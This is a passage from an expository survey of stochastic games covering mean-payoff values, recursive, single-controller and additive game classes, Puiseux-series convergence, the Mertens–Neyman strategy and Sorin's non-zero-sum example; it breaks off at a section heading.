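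The finite and infinite games always have the same value. Suppose player 1 can guarantee v in the finite game. In the infinite game, player 1 follows the same strategy but deletes each cycle from the remembered history when it closes. Every deleted cycle has an average reward of at least v, and the remaining history never contains more moves than there are states. The average reward after n stages is therefore at least v − c/n for some constant c. The same argument for player 2 gives the corresponding upper bound.

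This strategy still depends on the history of play, and the last part of the proof removes that dependence. Let a be a state where player 1 has several moves. We change the finite game so that both players forget the past when play first reaches a. This does not change the value. The mean payoff of the infinite game does not depend on what happened before a, so a player who could secure v at the start can still secure v from a. In the changed game, a return to a ends play, so player 1 moves from a at most once and needs only one of the moves there. Player 1 can therefore still secure v after the other moves are deleted. Repeating this for each of player 1's states leaves one move in each, which is a pure stationary strategy.

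Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski allowed both players to move from the same position at different times. In that case, the finite game must stop only when a position repeats with the same player to move. If it stops whenever a position repeats, regardless of whose turn it is, the theorem can fail. They gave an example in which a player with memory secures 1/3 but no positional strategy secures more than 0.

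In *Memoryless determinacy of parity and mean payoff games*, Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov (2004) later gave a direct induction on the finite game, without going back and forth between the two games. In *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*, Ohlmann (2023) lists five other proofs of the theorem and notes that they all need a finite graph. On infinite graphs, pure stationary strategies can fail to be optimal even when each position has only two moves.

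### Recursive games

Everett studied games with simultaneous moves in which every reward is 0 until play reaches an absorbing state, which then pays a fixed amount, positive or negative, forever. Everett called them recursive games and proved in 1957 that both players have stationary ε-optimal strategies. The penny game of the first section is an example. A small change to it shows when an exactly optimal strategy exists. Let a correct guess of "tails" pay c instead of 1:

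| | Player 2 hides heads | Player 2 hides tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses "tails" | play another round | c forever |
| Player 1 guesses "heads" | 1 forever | 0 forever |

If player 1 guesses "tails" with probability p < 1 in every round, the payoff is 1 when player 2 always hides heads and cp when player 2 always hides tails. These are the only replies to check, because player 2 has a pure stationary best reply. Player 2 can limit player 1's payoff to 1 by always hiding heads, or to c by always hiding tails.

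Thuijsman's *Recursive Games* works out the case c = 2, where the value is 1 and any p with 1/2 ≤ p < 1 guarantees player 1 exactly 1. When c = 1, the value is also 1, but player 1 is guaranteed only p and has no optimal strategy, as the first section showed.

Shapley's equation does not determine the value of such a game. For c = 2 and no discounting, it requires the one-stage game with entries v, 2, 1 and 0 to have value v, which holds for every v between 1 and 2. Everett instead approached the value from below, using a guess θ for which the one-stage game is worth strictly more than θ.

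Take the original game, c = 1, and θ = 0.9. The one-stage game has entries 0.9 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 0 in the second. Its value is 10/11, which player 1 guarantees by guessing "tails" with probability 10/11. Define a score that equals 0.9 while play continues and the payoff once play has ended. While play continues, each round raises the expected score by at least 10/11 − 0.9, about 0.009. The score never exceeds 1, so play ends with probability 1, and player 1's expected payoff is at least 0.9.

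The strict increase matters when θ is positive because endless play gives player 1 a payoff of 0. In states where the value is 0 or negative, endless play does not hurt player 1, so the one-stage game only needs a value of at least θ.

In 1972 Orkin gave an inductive proof of Everett's theorem in *Recursive matrix games*. In 1992 Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that player 1 can also build nearly optimal stationary strategies from optimal strategies for the discounted game. Player 1 uses a discounted optimal strategy, for a small enough λ, in states with positive value, and the limit of these strategies as λ tends to 0 in all other states. In the game with c = 2, the discounted optimal strategy at λ = 0.01 has p ≈ 0.495 and guarantees a mean payoff of about 0.990.

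Values can be irrational even when stationary strategies suffice. Thuijsman gives a recursive game with two states. State 1 is the penny game with c = 1, except that "play another round" leads to state 2. State 2 is the same game with every payoff negated, except that "play another round" leads back to state 1. The values v₁ and v₂ satisfy v₁ = 1/(2 − v₂) and v₂ = −1/(2 + v₁). By symmetry v₂ = −v₁, so v₁² + 2v₁ − 1 = 0 and v₁ = √2 − 1, about 0.414.

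A recursive game whose only nonzero payoff is 1, for reaching a target, is a reachability game. Chatterjee and colleagues note that in these games the player trying to reach the target may have only ε-optimal strategies, but the player trying to prevent this always has an optimal stationary strategy.

The Big Match is not recursive, because player 1 receives 1 for each correct prediction of R while play goes on. Player 1 would give up these payoffs by stopping.

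### Games in which every state keeps recurring

A game is called irreducible or ergodic if, under every pair of stationary strategies, play returns to every state infinitely often with probability 1. The starting state then has no effect on the long-run average, so all states have the same value. Gillette's paper covered these games too, with the same faulty step. *The Complexity of Ergodic Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) credits Hoffman and Karp (1966) with showing that stationary strategies are enough, and with an algorithm that improves strategies step by step.

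Vrieze obtains the result as a limit of discounted games. The proof takes discount rates λ₁, λ₂, … that tend to 0 and optimal stationary strategies αₙ and βₙ for each λₙ. A stationary strategy is a finite list of probabilities, so some subsequence converges to a pair (α, β). Because every state recurs under every stationary pair, the share of time that play spends in each state varies continuously with the players' probabilities, and the discounted payoff of (αₙ, βₙ) converges to the mean payoff of (α, β). The inequalities that make αₙ and βₙ optimal also hold in the limit, so α and β are optimal for the mean payoff. The proof also works when play visits some states only finitely often, provided that every stationary pair has only one group of states in which play can settle.

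This continuity fails in the Big Match. If player 2 always plays L, every αₙ gives a mean payoff of 1, but the limit strategy, which never stops, gives 0.

A single equation describes these games. Suppose that a number g and a vector w satisfy

g + w(s) = val[ r(s, a, b) + Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′) ]

for every state s. In terms of the last section, the undiscounted Shapley operator Ψ has no fixed point here unless g = 0, but it moves w up by the same amount g in every state. The number w(s) measures the advantage of starting in s. If player 1 uses an optimal mixed action of the matrix on the right in each state, then whatever player 2 does,

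E[ r_t + w(s_{t+1}) ] ≥ g + w(s_t).

Adding this up over T stages shows that the expected average reward is at least g − 2W/T, where W is the largest absolute value of w. The law of large numbers for sums of this kind shows that the long-run average is at least g. Vrieze's monograph shows that g and w exist exactly when all states have the same value and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

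If all states have the same mean-payoff value but play need not return to each of them, optimal stationary strategies may not exist, but ε-optimal ones do. Suppose player 2 uses a stationary strategy that is optimal in the game with a small discount rate λ. Against any stationary strategy of player 1, the mean payoff equals the long-run average of the discounted payoffs from the states that play visits. Each of these payoffs is at most the discounted value of its state, which is close to the common mean-payoff value when λ is small, so the mean payoff is at most slightly above the common value. The same argument gives player 1 an ε-optimal stationary strategy. The argument fails in the Big Match because its states have different values, namely 1 and 0 in the two absorbing states and 1/2 in the non-absorbing state.

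For games in general, there is a weaker guarantee that each player has at least one starting state from which some stationary strategy is optimal. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, attributes this result to Tijs and Vrieze in 1986 and gives a shorter proof. In the Big Match, the absorbing states satisfy the theorem, so it does not guarantee player 1 an optimal stationary strategy from the state where the choice matters.

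The value of a recurring-state game can also be irrational when all payoffs and transition probabilities are rational. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen give an example with fair coin tosses in which the value is √3 and both players choose their first action with probability 4 − 2√3, about 0.54. They also show that ε-optimal strategies never require probabilities smaller than exponentially small.

### One player controls the transitions

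In a single-controller game both players' actions affect the rewards, but only one player's action affects the next state. If player 2 is the controller, the transition probabilities have the form p(t | s, j), where j is player 2's action. In 1975 Stern proved that these games have a value, using strategies that depend on the stage number and the starting state. Parthasarathy and Raghavan showed in 1981 that both players have optimal stationary strategies, with rational probabilities if the rewards and transition probabilities are rational.

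The gain from having a single controller is easiest to see in the discounted game. Let x_i(s) be the probability with which player 1 plays i in state s. Player 1 guarantees the payoffs v(s) if, for every state s and every action j of player 2,

v(s) ≤ λ Σ_i x_i(s) r(s, i, j) + (1 − λ) Σ_t p(t | s, j) v(t).

In a general game the transition probabilities also depend on i, so the inequality contains products of the unknowns x_i(s) and v(t). When player 2 controls the transitions, these products disappear and all constraints are linear. Maximising the sum of the v(s) is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Linear programs with rational data have rational solutions.

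For the mean payoff, Hordijk and Kallenberg and, independently, Vrieze found a similar program. It has two unknowns g(s) and w(s) for each state, together with the probabilities x_i(s):

- maximise Σ_s g(s), subject to
- g(s) ≤ Σ_t p(t | s, j) g(t) for all s and j,
- g(s) + w(s) ≤ Σ_i x_i(s) r(s, i, j) + Σ_t p(t | s, j) w(t) for all s and j,
- x_i(s) ≥ 0 and Σ_i x_i(s) = 1 for all s.

The first group of constraints prevents player 2 from steering play, on average, to states where player 1's guarantee g is lower. The second ensures that if the reward at some stage falls short of g, the expected w rises enough to make up for it. Since w is bounded, the total shortfall is bounded too. As with the single equation for recurring-state games, x therefore secures at least g(s) from every state s.

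Player 2's strategy comes from the dual program, the minimisation problem paired with the linear program, which has the same optimal value. In each state, some of its variables are proportional to how often player 2 plays each action in the long run, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives player 2's mixed action. These variables are 0 in states that play eventually leaves for good, so the probabilities there come from a second set of dual variables. Vrieze proves that player 1 can get at most g against this strategy, so g is the value and both strategies are optimal.

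Raghavan's article contains a small example with two states. Each column below is an action of player 2, which also decides the next state:

| | In 1, stay in 1 | In 1, go to 2 | In 2, go to 1 | In 2, stay in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays row 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays row 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The linear program gives the value 3 in both states, with w = 1 in state 1 and w = 0 in state 2. Player 1 always plays row 1 in state 1 and plays each row with probability 1/2 in state 2. The expected rewards in the four columns are then 3, 4, 2 and 3. The average reward is 3 if player 2 stays in either state, and also if player 2 alternates between them, since 4 and 2 average to 3. If player 2 plays each column with probability 1/2 in both states, the expected reward is 3.5 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2, whichever row player 1 plays. Play spends half its time in each state, so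 the average is again 3.

Player 2's coin toss is optimal for all small λ. Parthasarathy and Raghavan proved that the controlling player always has a stationary strategy that is Blackwell optimal, but the other player may not. In this example, player 1's only optimal strategy at discount rate λ puts probability λ/8 on row 2 in state 1, and this probability shrinks to 0 like the stopping probability in the Big Match. Taking the limit does no harm here because player 1's rare action changes the rewards only slightly and never affects the next state, whereas the rare action in the Big Match ends the game.

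### Switching control and additive games

In a switching-control game, a single player controls the transitions from each state, and that player may differ from state to state. Filar introduced these games in 1979 and proved that both players have optimal stationary strategies, again with rational probabilities and values when the data are rational. One linear program is not enough to solve such a game, but finitely many are. *A Finite Algorithm for the Switching Control Stochastic Game* (Vrieze, Tijs and colleagues, 1983) gives an algorithm that fixes player 1's mixed actions in the states player 1 controls, which leaves a game in which player 2 controls every transition. The algorithm solves a finite sequence of these games. The Big Match is not a switching-control game, because in its undecided state player 1 decides whether play ends and player 2 decides how it ends.

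The players can also share control of a state in a way that keeps their influences apart. In a game with additive rewards and additive transitions, or ARAT game, the reward is the sum of a part that depends on player 1's action and a part that depends on player 2's, and so is every transition probability:

r(s, a, b) = r₁(s, a) + r₂(s, b) and p(t | s, a, b) = p₁(t | s, a) + p₂(t | s, b).

The transitions work like a lottery in which chance first selects a player, with odds that depend only on the state, and that player's action then determines the next state. Every entry of the matrix in Shapley's equation is now the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. Player 1 picks the action with the largest first number and player 2 the action with the smallest second number, so neither has reason to randomise or guess the other's action. The argument for turn-based games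 then applies unchanged, because it used only the fact that pure stationary strategies are optimal in the discounted game. Raghavan, Tijs and Vrieze proved the theorem in 1985. Thuijsman and Raghavan (1997), in *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes*, point out that every turn-based game is both an ARAT game and a switching-control game.

The Big Match is not additive, because play moves to the "won" state only if player 1 stops and player 2 plays L.

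### Separable rewards and state-independent transitions

Sobel in 1981 and Parthasarathy and colleagues in 1984 studied games in which the players have the same actions in every state, the transition probabilities p(t | a, b) do not depend on the current state, and the reward is the sum c(s) + ρ(a, b), where c(s) is a bonus for being in state s and ρ(a, b) depends only on the actions. These are usually called SER-SIT games, short for separable rewards and state-independent transitions.

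The players can treat such a game as a single matrix game that they repeat forever. The current bonus c(s) is already settled when they choose, but their actions influence the bonus at the next stage. So credit that next bonus to the current choice, which gives the matrix

M(a, b) = ρ(a, b) + Σ_t p(t | a, b) c(t).

Over T stages this bookkeeping changes the expected total only at the first and last stages, so the mean payoff is the average of the entries of M that the players select. Both players do best to use an optimal mixed action for M at every stage, whatever the state, and the value of the game is val[M]. For example, suppose the players play matching pennies and player 1 wants a match. A match leads to state 2 and a mismatch to state 1, and the reward is 2 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. Then M has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the value is 1.

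This class excludes the Big Match because of its absorbing states. If the same actions move play in the same way from every state, a game cannot trap play in "won" and also let play reach "lost" from another state.

### The classes compared

Repeated rock-paper-scissors has one state, so it is a recurring-state game, a single-controller game, a switching-control game and a SER-SIT game. Players must randomise to play it optimally, so pure strategies are not enough in general for any of these four classes. The table also shows whether rational rewards and probabilities always give rational values.

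| Class | Pure strategies enough? | Optimal or ε-optimal stationary play | Rational values from rational data? | Feature of the Big Match that the class excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | Yes | Optimal | Yes | Both players choose at once |
| Recursive | No | ε-optimal, sometimes optimal | No | Rewards arrive before play ends |
| Every state recurs | No | Optimal | No | Play can enter a state it never leaves |
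| Single controller | No | Optimal | Yes | Both players influence the next state |
| Switching control | No | Optimal | Yes | Both players influence the next state from the same state |
| Additive rewards and transitions (ARAT) | Yes | Optimal | Yes | The next state depends on the combination of actions |
| Separable rewards, state-independent transitions (SER-SIT) | No | Optimal | Yes | The same actions have different effects in different states |

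## A value for every game, at the price of memory, 1974 to 1981

By 1970 mathematicians knew that the mean payoff has a value in the Big Match, in recursive games, in turn-based games and in games where every state keeps recurring, but they didn't know whether it has one in every finite stochastic game. Kohlberg proved in 1974 that the value exists in a wider class of games, and Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that the discounted values converge in every finite stochastic game. Mertens and Neyman used that convergence in 1981 to prove that the mean payoff always has a value.

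### Absorbing games

An absorbing game has exactly one state that play can leave. The Big Match is an example, with "won" and "lost" as its absorbing states. In an absorbing state the players repeat one matrix game forever, so the value of that matrix can stand for the state. The only unknown is the value v of the state in which play is still going on. Suppose the actions a and b bring the reward r(a, b) and end play with probability p(a, b), and let g(a, b) be the expected final payoff if play ends there. Shapley's equation then has a single unknown:

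v = val[ λ r(a, b) + (1 − λ)( p(a, b) g(a, b) + (1 − p(a, b)) v ) ].

Kohlberg proved that every absorbing game has a mean-payoff value. The near-optimal strategies in this proof use a running record of past play, like Blackwell and Ferguson's counter. Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg (2009), in *Absorbing Games with Compact Action Spaces*, extended the result to some games with infinitely many actions, such as the numbers in an interval.

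Changing one entry of the Big Match produces an absorbing game that behaves quite differently:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays T | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Player 1 plays B | 0 forever | 1, and play goes on |

This is Everett's penny game with the players' roles exchanged and every payoff x replaced by 1 − x. Player 2 is the guesser, and L is the risky guess. Everett's game has value 1, so the mean-payoff value here is 0. Player 2 can get within ε of this value by playing L with probability ε at every stage, but cannot hold player 1 to exactly 0.

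With discounting, the one-stage game has entries 1 and 0 in the first row, and 0 and k = λ + (1 − λ)v in the second. Its value is k/(1 + k). Setting this equal to v gives

(1 − λ)v² + 2λv − λ = 0, so v = √λ/(1 + √λ).

In the discounted game, player 1 plays T with probability v and player 2 plays L with probability v. The square root comes from a trade-off for player 2. If player 2 plays L with probability q, player 1 can win at once with probability q. If player 1 waits instead, play lasts about 1/q stages, and player 1 collects a reward with weight about λ at each, about λ/q in total. These two amounts are equal when q is about √λ.

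The discounted value therefore approaches its limit slowly. It is 1/11 at λ = 0.01 and 1/101 at λ = 0.0001, and it falls below 0.001 only when λ is about one millionth. In a turn-based game the discounted value is a ratio of polynomials near λ = 0, so its distance from the limit shrinks at least in proportion to λ.

### Polynomial conditions and fractional powers

Bewley and Kohlberg proved that the discounted value of any finite game behaves much like this one. For each state s there are a positive whole number m and real numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, … such that, for all sufficiently small λ,

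v_λ(s) = a₀ + a₁λ^(1/m) + a₂λ^(2/m) + a₃λ^(3/m) + …

A series of this kind, in powers of λ^(1/m), is a Puiseux series. In the example m = 2, and the series is λ^(1/2) − λ + λ^(3/2) − λ² + …

The proof starts from the fact that finitely many polynomial conditions describe the value and the optimal strategies of a discounted game. Let x_a(s) and y_b(s) be the probabilities with which the players choose their actions in state s, and let M_ab(s) be the entries of the matrix in Shapley's equation, which are polynomials in λ and the numbers v(s′). The numbers v(s) are the values, and x and y are optimal, exactly when

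- the x_a(s) are nonnegative and add up to 1 in each state, and so are and do the y_b(s),
- Σ_a x_a(s) M_ab(s) ≥ v(s) for every s and b,
- Σ_b y_b(s) M_ab(s) ≤ v(s) for every s and a.

If we also treat λ as a variable, every condition is a polynomial equation or inequality. A set defined by finitely many such conditions, or a finite union of such sets, is called semi-algebraic.

The next step is to eliminate the strategies, keeping only λ and v. In the example, let p be the probability of T and q the probability of L. Player 1's conditions are p ≥ v and (1 − p)k ≥ v, and some p satisfies both exactly when v ≤ 1 − v/k. Player 2's conditions are q ≤ v and (1 − q)k ≤ v, and some q satisfies both exactly when v ≥ 1 − v/k. Together they give v = 1 − v/k, which is the quadratic equation above. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, eliminating variables from a semi-algebraic set in this way always leaves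 a semi-algebraic set. The graph of v_λ(s) as a function of λ is therefore semi-algebraic.

Neyman derives the series from this fact in *Real Algebraic Tools in Stochastic Games*. The graph of a function contains no open region of the plane, so inequalities alone cannot describe it. It must satisfy some polynomial equation P(λ, v) = 0, where P is not identically zero. For small λ, the solutions v form finitely many branches, each of which is a Puiseux series. In the example the branches are √λ/(1 + √λ) and −√λ/(1 − √λ). Different branches do not meet for small positive λ, and v_λ(s) varies continuously with λ, so it stays on one branch. Because v_λ(s) is bounded, its series has no negative powers of λ.

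Bewley and Kohlberg's original proof that v_λ converges applied Tarski's work on real closed fields, which are number systems that obey the same algebraic laws as the real numbers. According to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018), Szczechla, Connell, Filar and Vrieze gave another proof in the late 1990s, using the geometry of complex analytic varieties. Renault credits Oliu-Barton with a 2014 proof that uses elementary tools.

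The series also bounds the derivative of v_λ in λ by Cλ^(1/m − 1) for some constant C. This bound may grow without limit near λ = 0, as it does in the example, but the area under it is finite. So the total movement of v_λ as λ falls to 0 is finite, even along an infinite sequence of discount rates.

This finite movement also shows that v_n, the value of the average reward over n stages, has the same limit. Renault's proof compares v_n with w_n, the discounted value at λ = 1/n. The values v_{n+1} and w_{n+1} come from applying the undiscounted Shapley operator Ψ to n·v_n and n·w_{n+1} and dividing by n + 1. Since Ψ is nonexpansive,

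(n + 1)·|w_{n+1} − v_{n+1}| ≤ n·|w_n − v_n| + n·|w_{n+1} − w_n|,

where the bars denote the largest difference over all states. The movements |w_{n+1} − w_n| have a finite sum, and adding up the inequalities shows that the gap between w_n and v_n tends to 0.

The values v_n of the finite games need not have a fractional power series. Bewley and Kohlberg found a game in which v_n behaves like (ln n)/n for large n. Still, *The Semi-Algebraic Theory of Stochastic Games* proves a polynomial rate of convergence, uniform over all games with given numbers of states and actions and bounded payoffs.

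### Good play in every long game at once

The convergence of v_λ and v_n does not by itself give the infinite game a value, because players in the discounted and finite games know the discount rate or the number of stages and choose their strategies to fit. In the Big Match both limits are 1/2, but player 1's optimal strategy for one discount rate can do very badly at another.

A strategy of player 1 is uniformly ε-optimal if there is a number N such that, for every n ≥ N and every strategy of player 2,

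E[(r₁ + … + r_n)/n] ≥ v(s₁) − ε,

where v is the common limit of the discounted and finite-game values. The definition for player 2 reverses the inequality and replaces −ε with +ε. The number N may depend on the game and on ε but not on the opponent's strategy. In 1979 Monash independently announced a weaker theorem, in which N may depend on what player 2 does.

A uniform guarantee also covers other ways of weighting the stages. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) considers any weights π₁ ≥ π₂ ≥ … that add up to 1. The weighted payoff is a mixture of ordinary averages, in which the average over the first n stages has weight n(π_n − π_{n+1}). The averages over fewer than N stages have a combined weight of at most Nπ₁. If π₁ is small, as it is for discounted payoffs with a small λ, almost all the weight lies on averages long enough for the guarantee to hold.

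Guarantees for long finite games and for the mean payoff can differ when a game has infinitely many states. In an example from Neyman's chapter *Stochastic Games: Existence of the Minmax*, a coin toss at the start selects one of two reward streams. Both are made of longer and longer blocks of 0s and 1s, and one has a 1 wherever the other has a 0. The expected reward is 1/2 at every stage, so every finite game has value 1/2. But the blocks grow so fast that the running average on either stream keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so the expected limit inferior of the average is 0.

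Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, state that in every finite stochastic game, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that is ε-optimal both for the mean payoff and when the game lasts any sufficiently large finite number of stages. The abstract of their full paper, *Stochastic Games* (1981), states that stochastic games have a value.

### The strategy of Mertens and Neyman

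A near-optimal strategy must keep play in states with a high value and also collect rewards that match that value. Keeping the value high is not enough by itself. In the Big Match, player 1 must continue forever to be sure that the expected value of the next state never falls, but that strategy guarantees no reward.

An optimal action for the discounted game balances the two aims. As in the proof of Shapley's theorem, the expectation of λ r_t + (1 − λ) v_λ(s_{t+1}), given the play so far, is at least v_λ(s_t), whatever player 2 does. A larger λ puts more weight on the current reward. The inequality still holds if player 1 picks a new λ at every stage based on the play so far, and Mertens and Neyman use a running score to choose it. Their version keeps each λ for a block of stages, but in finite games player 1 can update it at every stage, as in the following version from Neyman's chapter.

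Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and choose a large number M. The score c_t starts at M. At each stage t, player 1 does the following:

1. Compute the discount rate λ_t = 1/(c_t (ln c_t)²).
2. Play an optimal mixed action for the game with discount rate λ_t in the current state s_t.
3. Observe the reward r_t and the next state s_{t+1}, and set c_{t+1} = max{ M, c_t + r_t − v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1}) + 2ε }.

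The score rises when the reward exceeds the value of the next state and falls when the reward is lower, apart from a small bonus of 2ε added at every stage. Player 1 is patient when the score is high, because there is no need to take risks for current rewards, and puts more weight on current rewards when the score is low.

In the Big Match, v_λ is 1/2 for every λ while play goes on. Each R then adds 1/2 + 2ε to the score, and each L subtracts 1/2 − 2ε unless the score is at its floor. Because v_λ does not depend on λ, the simpler rule λ = 1/c² also works. With that rule, the optimal stopping probability λ/(1 + λ) becomes 1/(c² + 1), which is close to Blackwell and Ferguson's 1/(h + 1)².

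### Why the score keeps the average near the value

The update rule turns the score into a ledger of rewards. Rearranging it gives

r_t ≥ v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1}) − 2ε + (c_{t+1} − c_t) − 1,

where the last term, −1, is needed only at stages that leave the score at its floor M. When these inequalities are added up over n stages, the changes in the score cancel except for c_{n+1} − c₁, which is not negative. The average reward is therefore at least the average of the values v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1}), minus 2ε, minus the fraction of stages that leave the score at the floor. It remains to show that the values do not decline much and that the score seldom hits the floor.

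The inequality for discounted play can be rewritten as

E[ v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1}) ] − v_{λ_t}(s_t) ≥ −λ_t E[ r_t − v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1}) ].

So a surplus of one unit in the reward costs at most λ_t in expected future value, and a shortfall of one unit raises the expected future value by at least λ_t. With a fixed rate, player 2 could let player 1 collect surplus after surplus until the future value was gone. Here each surplus raises the score, and the next one costs less. The most that player 1 can lose as the score climbs from c to infinity is the area under the curve of discount rates,

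∫ dx/(x (ln x)²) from c to ∞ = 1/ln c.

If M is large, 1/ln M is small, so even an endless series of surpluses costs little.

The proof makes this precise with the quantity

Y_t = v_{λ_t}(s_t) − 1/ln c_t,

the current value minus what player 1 may still lose. Any expected loss of value from a surplus is offset by the fall in 1/ln c_t, and the bonus of 2ε leaves a gain of about 2ελ_t. Two small errors reduce this gain. The rate changes slightly during the update, and the value function changes with it. For large M, Neyman shows that Y_t still rises in expectation by at least ελ_t/4 at each stage.

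The fractional power series controls the second error. In the game with value √λ/(1 + √λ), halving λ would change the value by roughly 0.3√λ, which is far more than λ when λ is small, so the strategy must change its rate gradually. At a score of one million, a one-point change in the score alters v_λ by less than 1 percent of λ. If the rate fell much faster as the score grew, the error could exceed the gain, but if it fell too slowly, the area under the curve would be infinite. Hansen and colleagues point out that the rate 1/(c (ln c)²) satisfies both conditions in every finite game, so player 1 need not know the exponent 1/m.

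Since Y_t rises in expectation, the expected value of the current state never falls below v_{λ₁}(s₁) − 1/ln M, which is within ε of v(s₁) for large M. Since Y_t stays between −1 and 1, its expected increases total at most 2, so the expected sum of the rates λ_t is at most 8/ε. Each stage with the score at its floor contributes λ(M) = 1/(M (ln M)²) to this sum. The expected number of such stages is therefore at most 8/(ελ(M)), whatever player 2 does and however long the game lasts, and their expected share of all stages tends to zero as the game gets longer.

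Neyman's bound on the expected average reward is v(s₁) − 5ε for every sufficiently long game, and the same bound holds for the mean payoff. In the infinite game, the sum of the rates is finite with probability 1, so the rates tend to 0 and player 1 becomes more and more patient. From some stage on, play visits only states with the same mean-payoff value.

The same reasoning applies to player 2 with the signs reversed, so every finite game has a value, and it equals the limit of the discounted values. Neyman's chapter also uses the argument in games with more than two players, each with separate rewards. For each player, there is a lowest long-run reward to which the others, randomising independently, can hold that player. The discounted values can fail to converge if the game is not finite, as in a stochastic game Renault describes, which has finitely many states but infinitely many actions,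 with continuous rewards and transitions.

### What the theorem leaves unanswered

The score summarises the past in one number, but that number can take more and more values as play continues. Hansen and colleagues count the memory states that the Mertens–Neyman strategy uses in the first n stages and find that the count can grow in proportion to n. The theorem does not settle whether a player needs that much memory. The Big Match shows only that some memory is necessary, and the number of states was not reduced to the order of log n for all games until 2025.

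The guarantee can also take a very large number of stages to apply. Hansen and colleagues prove theirs with the same rate function and a score that changes at random. Their proof requires M to be at least e^(8/ε) and covers games of at least 72/(ε²λ(M)) stages, which is more than 10⁴² stages for ε = 0.1. In a particular game, a rate of the form 1/c^(1+η) can reduce the number of stages needed, but the right η depends on the game's fractional powers.

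The strategy is also not an algorithm for solving the game, because to follow it player 1 must already know the discounted values and optimal actions for infinitely many discount rates. Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem guarantees that v_λ is close to the mean-payoff value once λ is small enough, but it gives no estimate of how small. Later work found that λ may have to be doubly exponentially small in the size of the game.

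## Near-equilibrium when the players are not opponents, 1986 to 2026

When the players have separate rewards, each player's best strategy depends on what the others do, so the goal is an ε-equilibrium rather than a strategy that guarantees the value. Players can hold one another to a plan by threatening to retaliate, but these threats require memory, even in some classes of game where opponents could play optimally with stationary strategies.

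### Discounted equilibria

Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every discounted game with finitely many players has an exact equilibrium in stationary strategies. If the other players use stationary strategies, a player faces a Markov decision process and has a stationary best reply. The discounted payoff varies continuously with the probabilities in the strategies, so a fixed-point theorem yields strategies that are best replies to one another.

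The mean payoff is not continuous in this sense, as the Big Match showed. According to *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2020), this discontinuity is the main difficulty in studying ε-equilibria, because it blocks the fixed-point argument.

In zero-sum games, the discounted values converge to the mean-payoff value as the discount rate λ goes to 0. In non-zero-sum games, taking the limit of discounted equilibria can fail to give an equilibrium of the undiscounted game. *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game* (Sorin, 1986) gives an example in which the discounted equilibrium payoffs stay away from every undiscounted equilibrium payoff.

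### Sorin's game

Each entry lists player 1's reward and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | (1, 0) forever | (0, 2) forever |
| Player 1 continues | (0, 1), and play goes on | (1, 0), and play goes on |

Player 1 gets the same rewards as in the Big Match. Player 2 gets 1 minus player 1's reward, or twice that if player 1 stops wrongly.

A player's punishment level is the lowest long-run payoff the others can hold that player to. It is 1/2 for player 1, which is the value of the Big Match, and 2/3 for player 2. Player 2 can expect 2/3 by playing L with probability 2/3 at every stage, whether player 1 stops or continues. Player 1 can hold player 2 to barely more than that with a strategy of Blackwell and Ferguson's type.

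With discounting, (1/2, 2/3) is the only equilibrium payoff. Let u be the highest payoff that player 1 gets in any equilibrium, and let t be the probability of L at the first stage of an equilibrium that achieves it. Sorin shows that both players must randomise at that stage, so player 1 is indifferent between stopping and continuing. Stopping is worth t, so u = t. If player 1 continues, the rest of the play is again an equilibrium and is worth at most u, so

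u ≤ λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)u.

Hence u ≤ 1 − t = 1 − u, so u ≤ 1/2. Player 1 can guarantee 1/2, so u = 1/2. A similar calculation gives 2/3 for player 2. Sorin obtains the same single payoff in every finite game.

In the discounted equilibrium, player 2 plays L with probability 1/2 and player 1 stops with probability λ/(λ + 2) at each stage. However small λ is, the stages before the stop carry two thirds of the total weight on average. Each player's average payoff in those stages is 1/2. From the stop onward, the average payoffs are (1/2, 1), so the equilibrium payoffs are (1/2, 2/3).

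Under the mean payoff, the rewards before a stop have no weight. If play never stops, the players' rewards add up to 1 at each stage, but their punishment levels add up to 7/6, so at least one player would do better by deviating. In equilibrium, play must therefore stop with probability close to 1. If a is the probability that player 1 stops on L, the payoff is (a, 2(1 − a)). Each player must get at least their punishment level, so a must lie between 1/2 and 2/3.

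Sorin proves that every payoff pair on the segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) occurs in equilibrium. At each pair, at least one player gets 1/9 or more above their discounted payoff.

To achieve (a, 2(1 − a)), player 2 plays L with probability a at every stage. Player 1 keeps a counter that rises by a after each R and falls by 1 − a after each L, and stops with a probability that shrinks as the counter grows. Against player 2's prescribed play, the counter has no drift and player 1 almost surely stops. Player 1 cannot gain by waiting, because stopping gives a and continuing gives only 1 − a per stage. If player 2 plays L less often, the counter climbs and player 1 rarely stops, so player 2 gets at most about a per stage, which is no more than 2(1 − a). If player 2 plays L more often, player 1 tends to stop on L, which gives player 2 nothing.

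In a repeated game, which has only one state, the equilibrium payoffs are all the feasible payoffs that give every player at least their punishment level. This result, the folk theorem, does not extend to Sorin's game, where (1/2, 2/3) is feasible and meets both punishment levels but is not an equilibrium payoff.

### Vieille's theorem

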